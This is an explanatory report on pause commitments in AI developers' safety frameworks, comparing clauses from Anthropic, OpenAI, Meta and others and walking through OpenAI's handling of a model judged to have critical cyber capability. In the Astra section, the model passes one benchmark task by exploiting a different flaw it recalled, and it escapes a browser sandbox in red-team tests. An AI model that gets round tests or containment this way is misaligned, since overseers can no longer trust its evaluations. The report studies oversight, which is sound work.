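# Pause commitments in AI safety frameworks: what triggers them, how they are carried out and whether they can be enforced

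## What a pause commitment is and where it comes from

A pause commitment is a statement by an AI developer that it will stop developing, releasing or offering a model under stated conditions. Developers usually make it inside a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from their most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These companies are mostly concerned about models that help someone make biological or chemical weapons, models that carry out serious cyberattacks, and models that can do AI research or act on their own with little human control.

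A "pause" can mean halting a training run, keeping a finished model off the market, or withdrawing a model from paying customers. These acts address different dangers and require the developer to give up different things.

### The stages at which work can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to updating a system already in use. Five points in this process matter for a pause.

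In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or audio through a new model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers (the weights) that hold what the model has learned. Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for outputs it wants and penalises the others. The developer alternates this with tests until the results are good enough. Its own staff and systems then start using the model, which is called internal deployment. At public release, the developer gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, or puts the weights online for anyone to download. After that, the developer keeps the service running.

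| If the developer stops only this | this carries on |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of a new model | Reinforcement learning on existing models, and all use of them |
| Reinforcement learning | Pre-training of the next model, and use of the last saved version |
| Internal deployment | Training, and service to customers on models already released |
| Public release | Training, and use by the developer's own staff |
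| Continued service | Training, internal use, and any copies of the weights that others have downloaded |

A deployment pause, a decision to hold back a model before it goes into use, keeps outsiders from misusing that model. It doesn't protect the weights from theft, because they exist from pre-training onwards and are worth stealing whether or not the model is in use. If the pause covers only public release, staff can also keep using the model inside the company. Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know particularly little about such internally deployed systems.

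A stop to training has roughly the opposite gap, because models already in service keep answering requests. They may also become more capable without a new training run, since a developer can add scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, remember and use tools) or let the model compute for longer on each answer. A development pause therefore has to cover any work that makes a model more capable, and readers learn little from an announcement that a company "has paused" unless it specifies which work has stopped.

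### If a model can, then the developer must

Most safety frameworks rest on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, under which a developer must respond in a particular way when a model reaches a capability threshold the developer has set in advance. Their example is a model that can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that ability, the developer strengthens security, controls who can use the model and for what, and adds live monitoring.

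In practice this takes two assessments. The developer first tests what the model can do without safeguards and compares the result with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that going ahead carries acceptable risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the same rule in the terms of risk management, with a "key risk indicator" for the danger and a "key control indicator" for the strength of the safeguards. Write *K* for the measured capability and *k* for the threshold, *S* for the safeguards in place and *s* for the safeguards that the threshold calls for. The rule is then:

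- if *K* ≥ *k*, go ahead only if *S* ≥ *s*.

Suppose a model has *K* ≥ *k* while *S* is still below *s*. The developer can strengthen the safeguards until they reach *s*, or it can try to remove the capability, though Bengio and colleagues report that current methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can be fragile and can damage other abilities. Both options take time and either may fail. Until the work is finished, the developer can keep the rule only by not going ahead, which is a pause. A developer that means to follow its if-then rule has therefore already accepted that it may have to pause, even if its framework never uses the word. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should explicitly commit the developer to pausing development or deployment until the controls are sufficient.

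Which activity has to stop depends on which safeguard is missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes an unusually clear example from G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary protections against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security. This distinction seems sound because people need access to a model to misuse it, but a model can be worth stealing before it is deployed, and more training makes it more worth stealing.

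So far, if-then rules have usually led developers to add safeguards rather than pause. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers found that new models set off early warnings, or could not rule out that further tests would show a crossed threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The pause applies when those safeguards are not ready. Even then, the developer can avoid pausing by changing *k* or *s*, since it wrote both.

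### The six parts of a complete commitment

For anyone outside the company to rely on a pause commitment, it needs:

- A trigger, the finding or event that sets off the stop. Under an if-then rule the trigger has two halves, a crossed threshold and a missing safeguard, and people inside a company can argue about either.
- A person who decides that the trigger has been met. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.
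- An action, such as ending a training run, withholding a release or withdrawing a model. Some developers go as far as deleting the weights, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the points on which frameworks differ.
- A scope: which models, which stages of work, which users. A halt that covers one named model leaves its successor free to train.
- A restart condition, meaning what the developer must show before work resumes. Without one, the pause can end on the day it becomes inconvenient.
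- A means of checking that the work really stopped. Bengio and colleagues describe outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks as limited so far, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

A weakness in one part of a pause commitment tends to undermine the other parts. A precise numerical trigger is of little use if nobody has the authority to declare that it has been met, and a firm order to stop is hard to trust if nobody outside can inspect the computers.

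### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

METR put forward the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, found 73 separate commitments in that version. Anthropic has since revised the policy, most heavily in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions, up to 3.4.

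OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a first Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta. It scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. It based its limits on the score after safeguards. According to the text quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, OpenAI could deploy only models at "medium" or below, and could develop further only models at "high" or below. The framework therefore included two pauses, one on release for models that stayed at "high" despite safeguards, and one on both release and further development for models that stayed at "critical".

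Google DeepMind had also published a framework by the time governments took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary promises, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

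The pause commitment is in the fourth paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies agreed to continue development and deployment only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below those thresholds.

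Measured against the six parts, this is strong on action and on scope, since it takes in development as well as deployment. On the rest it leaves a good deal to the companies:

- Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate".
- Each company also makes the assessment of remaining risk. The text obliges it to assign roles and responsibilities but names no office that must take the decision.
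- The restart condition is there by implication: work may go on once the company judges the risk to be back under the threshold.
- For checking, the companies owe public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

The promise not to develop a model "at all" is also harder to apply than it looks. A company normally finds out that a model is over a threshold by testing it, and by then the model exists, at least in part. The promise can then only mean that the company will develop the model no further. A company can keep it literally only if it can forecast before a training run that the result will be too dangerous, and decides not to start.

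### How many developers have published a framework

When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, three companies had detailed ones. By March 2025 there were twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026, but he included only frameworks that grew out of the Seoul process, so his count could omit developers that adopted one outside it.

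Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, for a total of twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six that had published nothing as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

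Having a framework is not the same as having a pause in it. In its edition of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. These are not the same companies:

| Conditions METR found | Developers |
|---|---|
| For halting both | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| For halting deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
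| For halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

All twelve companies have agreed to the Seoul promise, which covers both development and deployment. Ten agreed in May 2024, and Magic and Nvidia did so later. On METR's reading, half of the twelve had included both parts of the promise in their own policies.

Even that is probably generous, because METR counted clauses of very different strength, from Meta's flat "stop development" to Nvidia's mention of mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". METR's list did not include Nvidia in March 2025. Zhu records no second labelled version of Nvidia's document, so it is more likely that METR changed its reading than that Nvidia made a new promise. METR first proposed this kind of policy, though it says that indexing the policies is not an endorsement.

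The survey is also partly out of date. Zhu records that six of the twelve developers have issued new versions since the start of 2026, including four of the six that had both kinds of halt. In Seoul the companies had reserved the right to change their approach, provided they were open about the changes and gave reasons. Zhu compared successive versions line by line and judged that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where developers published an account of a revision, 64% of the material changes, including additions, were not clearly disclosed in it. That share falls to 30% if naming the general class of commitment counts as disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. These figures cover all kinds of commitments, not only pauses. Language models coded the changes and Zhu checked the results, with no second human coder.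 Even if the true share of weakening is considerably lower, readers need to know the date of a framework version to interpret its pause clause.

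## Implied pauses, explicit halts and optional pauses

The halting conditions that METR counted bind developers to very different degrees, and most of the difference lies in the wording. There are three kinds:

- In an implied pause, the developer makes it a rule that work may not go on without certain safeguards. Readers have to infer that work stops if the safeguards are missing.
- In an explicit halt, the developer names the stop itself as the thing it will do.
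- In an optional pause, the developer says that it may pause, or that it will consider pausing.

### Anthropic has used all three

Anthropic built the first version of its policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the first policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. That seems a fair reading of the whole policy, but the quoted sentence covers only training, and "implicitly" means that readers have to derive the pause from other rules.

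Anthropic had made the pause explicit by version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025. METR quotes the procedure for a model that needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, before Anthropic had them ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also compare the capabilities of any model in pre-training with those of the model that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that the standard was sufficient.

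Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. That description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was, given the interim measures.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It promises that it "will delay" both only in two situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing. With version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy didn't require it, and that this had also been true of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Any company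 can pause its own work, with or without a policy, so this clarification mostly shows Anthropic's attitude.

### OpenAI's clause for Critical models

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" opens a new route to such harm. In cybersecurity, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

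OpenAI included a pause for Critical models in two places, in different terms. The explicit halt is in the table of thresholds, where OpenAI must "halt further development" in all three areas until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The implied pause is in the main text, where OpenAI requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

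OpenAI can end the explicit halt by specifying the safeguards, which it could do in a document, but it can end the implied pause only with safeguards that work. The implied pause is therefore more demanding, although it is less direct. The explicit halt also appears in a column that OpenAI labels "guidelines", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

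OpenAI had its first real test of these clauses in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation met new security requirements and could continue, but a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to compliant environments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

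This response looks more like the implied pause than the explicit halt. OpenAI applied the implied rule both to models that have reached Critical and to those it forecasts will. In August it stopped the work that lacked safeguards and let other work continue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the explicit halt ever applied. OpenAI may have specified its Critical safeguards before it made the designation, in which case it was not required to halt.

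OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, it said the revision was still to be done. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version.

### One case under each kind of wording

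Suppose a company is training a model, and its staff already use an early version of it. On 1 March, tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The safeguards for that threshold won't be ready until 1 June, so the company will have the dangerous capability without the safeguards for about thirteen weeks. Suppose also that an outsider learns all of this, which in practice is far from certain.

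If the company had adopted Anthropic's 2023 wording, it should stop training more powerful models on 2 March, but nobody has promised to give that order. The company could claim that the current run only improves the same model and so doesn't produce a "more powerful" one, or that it is complying with the safety procedures because it is preparing the safeguards. Staff could also keep using the early version, since the wording covers only training. The outsider could call continued training a breach but would have to argue for it, and the company could dispute the argument.

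OpenAI's explicit halt has little effect in this case. The halt ends once the company has specified its safeguards, and a company that can name the day they will be ready has presumably done so already. If so, it met that condition before 1 March, and the halt clause doesn't stop it from training on 2 March. OpenAI's other rule does require it to wait until the safeguards are good enough.

If the company had not yet specified its safeguards, it would have to halt on 2 March, and an outsider could identify continued training as a breach without a chain of inference. The company and the outsider might still disagree about what "further development" means, because OpenAI doesn't define the phrase where it uses it. The phrase certainly seems to cover more training of this model, but it's less clear whether it covers a successor, or training meant only to make the model safer.

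Anthropic's wording of May 2025 would bind the company more tightly. On 2 March it would look for interim measures. If it found some that gave the same assurance, it could continue training, and an outsider would have to show that the measures were inadequate before calling this a breach. If it found none, it would have to stop training any model at least as capable as this one. The halt would last until 1 June and for as long afterwards as it took to establish that the safeguards were sufficient. Of these clauses, only this one explicitly requires a halt and keeps it in force until the safeguards exist.

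Leaving aside the clauses about competitors, the optional wording of version 3.4 requires the company only to consider a pause. If its executives strongly considered one and decided against it, an outsider could criticise the decision but couldn't call it a breach.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. For some models in internal use, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public. In the invented case, that deadline would fall on 31 March if the threshold concerned one of those two risks. From then on, the outsider could say that Anthropic had breached the policy by not publishing the analysis, but not by failing to pause.

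### The clauses of seven developers

The next table sorts the clauses of seven large developers by kind. It uses the versions discussed above for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the wording METR quoted in December 2025 for the other five. Zhu found that half of the twelve developers had issued new versions in 2026, so some of the wording METR quoted is probably out of date.

| Developer and version | Development | Deployment |
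|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Optional: "would strongly consider pausing". Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | The same clauses |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Explicit at Critical: "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards. Also implied, until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Explicit at High: it does not deploy until it has sufficiently minimised the risk |
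| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Implied: it accepts the risk of further development if, for example, safeguards and security are adequate | Implied: it deploys externally only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Explicit at "critical": "we will stop development" if it cannot mitigate the risk | Explicit at "high": "Do not release" |
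| xAI (as of December 2025) | METR found none | Implied: the model must stay below set failure rates on two tests |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Explicit: "we will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | The same clause |
| Amazon (as of December 2025) | METR found none | Explicit: "we will not deploy the model until" it has added appropriate safeguards |

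These developers make firmer promises about deployment than about development. Six of the seven have an explicit or implied rule against releasing a model without safeguards, but only four have one against training it further. This may be partly because a developer can hold back a release by doing nothing but has to act to stop a training run. Stopping a run also delays both the current product and the next one.

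The explicit halts differ mainly in how they end. Meta will not develop a model further until it has "identified" adequate mitigations. This wording is close to OpenAI's "specified" and has the same weakness. In the invented case, a company with Meta's clause could argue on 2 March that it had already identified the safeguards and was only waiting for them. Amazon must both identify and implement its additional safeguards before its halt ends. Microsoft will wait until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk", which might take any length of time, and Microsoft itself judges when that has happened.

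Meta's framework also includes a shorter pause. If a model appears to enable one of the framework's listed threat scenarios in a way that nothing else does, Meta will pause development while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. This is useful because development stops before the question is settled. If Meta does find other barriers, however, it adds the new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, so a model can leave the critical level without any new safeguard.

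Google DeepMind's clauses are the hardest to hold it to. It lists conditions under which it will accept the risk of further development, but introduces them with "for example", so it can accept the risk on other grounds too. The conditions also contain alternatives, so security can be adequate because it reaches the recommended level, because it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or because Google DeepMind otherwise assesses it as adequate. In the invented case, the company could therefore continue training without meeting the recommended security level and still comply with its framework.

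xAI has the most precise conditions in the table. A model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it has to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the test results could check these conditions, although the second is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. xAI also introduces its framework as a set of thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". On a strict reading, this makes even the numerical conditions optional.

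Rules meant for several companies tend to take the implied form. METR quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories will proceed with development, sale or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. A company would have to show adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed capability limit, though OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this. Both rules require the developer to justify going ahead. This is the main advantage of well-drafted implied wording, because a developer under an explicit halt can continue until someone establishes that it must stop.

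### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues measured more broadly how firm these documents are. They drew their criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted each one, and published the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores were expected, since risk management is younger in AI than in the industries the assessment borrowed from. A company that matched the best practice of any developer on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying clauses that a competitor has already adopted, without waiting for new science.

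The study places the commitment to pause under risk analysis and evaluation. The median score for that part was 17%, and a company that copied every developer's best practice would reach only 39%, the lowest such figure in the study. These scores also cover other matters, such as how developers define the risk they will tolerate. All twelve developers scored below 25% on that definition, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This weakens implied pauses in particular, because if a developer promises to go ahead only when the risk is acceptable but never says how much risk is acceptable, an outsider can't show that it should have stopped.

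Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as halting development. They concluded that the frameworks are better suited to helping a company manage its own risks than to helping outsiders hold it to account. METR's count gives a more favorable picture, because a developer can have a condition for halting while keeping full discretion over when it applies.

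The scores have limits, several of which the authors list. The authors scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. A developer that wrote a firm promise and ignored it would therefore score above one that wrote a vague promise and acted well. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic has rewritten the top-scoring policy, including the part about pausing.

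### The case for flexible wording

Some of developers' reasons for avoiding firm clauses are good. The first is that the science is uncertain. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised its definition of that kind of threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

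The second reason is false alarms. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold that automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, where it would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. If a model had reached the original threshold in that first year, Anthropic might have stopped work because of a danger it later decided wasn't there.

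Firm rules can also make safety work worse. Anthropic originally had to test its models every three months, and found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It once finished three days late because staff were improving the tests, which technically broke the policy but was probably a good decision.

All of this is evidence for flexibility about when a threshold has been crossed and what counts as an adequate safeguard, but it is much weaker evidence for flexibility about what to do next. A developer could leave those judgements to experts, revise the threshold as the science improves, and still promise to stop training if the experts find that the threshold has been crossed without adequate safeguards. Anthropic did roughly this for more than a year. When it loosened its testing rules in October 2024, it said that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy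 models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 combined the looser tests with "we will pause training". Capabilities are still hard to measure, but they were also hard to measure in 2025, when the policy had an explicit halt, so this difficulty can't fully explain why the pause became optional in 2026. Anthropic gives the behaviour of competitors as the main reason for the rewrite.

The argument from false alarms also needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a model really is dangerous, *H* the harm to expect if it is and the company carries on without safeguards, and *C* the cost of pausing. A pause is worth its cost when

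- *p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 5% chance of danger, that the expected harm if the danger is real is $10 billion, and that a pause costs $200 million. The expected harm from carrying on is $500 million, so the company should pause, even though 19 out of 20 such pauses would be false alarms. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a weak objection when the possible harm is large enough, but a strong one if pauses are very expensive or the threshold is badly chosen, as Anthropic's early threshold for self-copying models was.

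On the same numbers, a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm itself has a financial reason not to pause, because its own expected loss is $50 million, well below the cost of pausing. Its executives may care about more than the company's losses, but optional wording leaves the decision to the people who pay for the pause, at the moment when it costs them most. A member of Anthropic's board, quoted by Semafor, wrote in favour of responding flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects his judgement to fail once he hears the Sirens, which is a fairly good argument for deciding in advance.

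The events of 2026 give some support to the flexible side, because companies paused even though no clause clearly required them to. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August, before it had designated any model as Critical. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

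It's hard to know how much weight to put on this, because outsiders hear about the pauses that happened but mostly not about the times when executives considered a pause and decided against it. Under an optional clause, those decisions break no promise. A developer that paused one in ten times it considered doing so could look much the same from outside as one that paused every time.

Firm wording has a weakness too, because the developer can rewrite it before it applies. Two weeks after Anthropic reported that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research, it replaced the policy that contained the explicit pause. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that this difficulty caused the change. Still, a company has more reason to change a firm clause as its models approach the threshold, whereas it has no need to change an optional one. A rewrite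 is at least public and dated, usually with a list of changes, so outsiders can see that the commitment has become weaker.

A developer could meet most of the objections to firm wording by making the first pause short. Meta's promise to pause development while it investigates is a firm commitment, but if the alarm is false, the company loses only the time the investigation takes. In the invented case, a company with such a clause would stop on 2 March, and an outsider could tell whether it had. It would still need a second clause for the weeks between the end of the investigation and 1 June, to keep the work stopped until the safeguards were in place.

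## What triggers a pause

A promise to stop has no effect until somebody decides that its condition holds. Developers have used four kinds of condition, and each needs different evidence:

- A measured capability threshold. Testers have to show that the model can do the dangerous thing, and work goes on if the results are unclear.
- A finding that the developer can't rule the threshold out. Unclear results are enough to stop work, or at least to bring it under stricter controls.
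- An incident or a monitoring alert. Somebody has to show that a model did something it shouldn't have, or probably did. Nobody has to establish what the model can do in general.
- A fixed waiting period for every new model. The only thing to establish is that the developer has finished training one.

The gap between showing a capability and failing to rule it out can be wide. Suppose the test results are compatible with any capability from *L* at the low end to *U* at the high end, and the threshold is *k*. A clause that needs a demonstrated capability applies when

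- *L* ≥ *k*,

and a clause that needs only an open possibility applies when

- *U* ≥ *k*.

In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a framework set its threshold at exactly double the earlier speed, nobody could tell from these figures whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the interval includes values both below and above 2. Work would continue if the framework required a pause only once a crossing had been shown, but would stop if it required a pause until a crossing had been ruled out.

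### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI applied both standards to Astra, one after the other. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

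In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large advance in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and from experts' assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It said so publicly the next day, without publishing any scores.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence for 25 days. Its main tests, as it described them on 1 September and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), were:

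- ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. The model gets a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to work its way up to running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.
- An internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days along the way.
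- Expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI built the internal version because it doubted the perfect score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. This is still hacking, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find unknown flaws. The internal version and the expert-led attacks are much better evidence of that ability.

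On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI judged its own model both times, and it did not name the people or body that made the finding in either announcement. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited multiple zero-days, some in widely used software and mobile systems. But Astra left most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the hardest category, "elite".

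It isn't obvious that this evidence meets the threshold as written. One browser, one operating system and a JavaScript engine are arguably not "many" critical systems, even with Irregular's findings added, and OpenAI published nothing that separately establishes "all severity levels". OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard than "without human intervention". So OpenAI seems to have interpreted vague wording cautiously. A developer that preferred to continue could have concluded from the same evidence that the threshold had not been met, and cited Irregular's unsolved challenges.

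The lower standard of proof, "cannot rule out", mostly changed the timing of OpenAI's response. From 7 August, OpenAI put stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring around Astra and paused internal work that didn't yet comply. If it had waited for a positive finding, the measures that depended on Astra's capabilities could have come 25 days later. OpenAI had already tightened some controls because of a security incident, so the finding doesn't account for all of the change. By the time OpenAI had measured Astra's capabilities against the threshold and designated it as Critical, it believed its safeguards were good enough for release, and it announced no new pause.

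In this one case, the suspicion turned out to be right, at least in OpenAI's view. But a developer that acts on suspicion will also stop work on models that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI limited this problem by restricting the work first and deciding on the label later.

### Why thresholds are hard to apply

The wording of a threshold can make it hard to tell whether it has been crossed. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, and it is met when there is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" this definition. METR published its report a few days after the filing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought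 from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

These people are looking at roughly the same facts, but the word "dramatically" doesn't set a clear threshold. "Attributable to AI" is a separate problem. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics who noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Others complained that the public report lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic had redacted so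 much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

Even the size of the speed-up depends on which models are counted. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone who watches only public models would therefore see less acceleration than Anthropic's staff do.

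A numerical threshold doesn't remove these disagreements. To help judge whether a model could assist a novice with biological weapons, OpenAI uses 60 multiple-choice questions, many about laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. Its "indicative threshold" is 80%, the score that the most common expert answers would get. Astra scored 63% if its refusals to answer count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, reasoning that a model may know an answer that it declines to give. This is the cautious choice, but it makes the result depend mostly on how OpenAI treats refusals. The gap between the two scores will tend to grow as developers get better at training models to refuse. For its tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI instead reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model.

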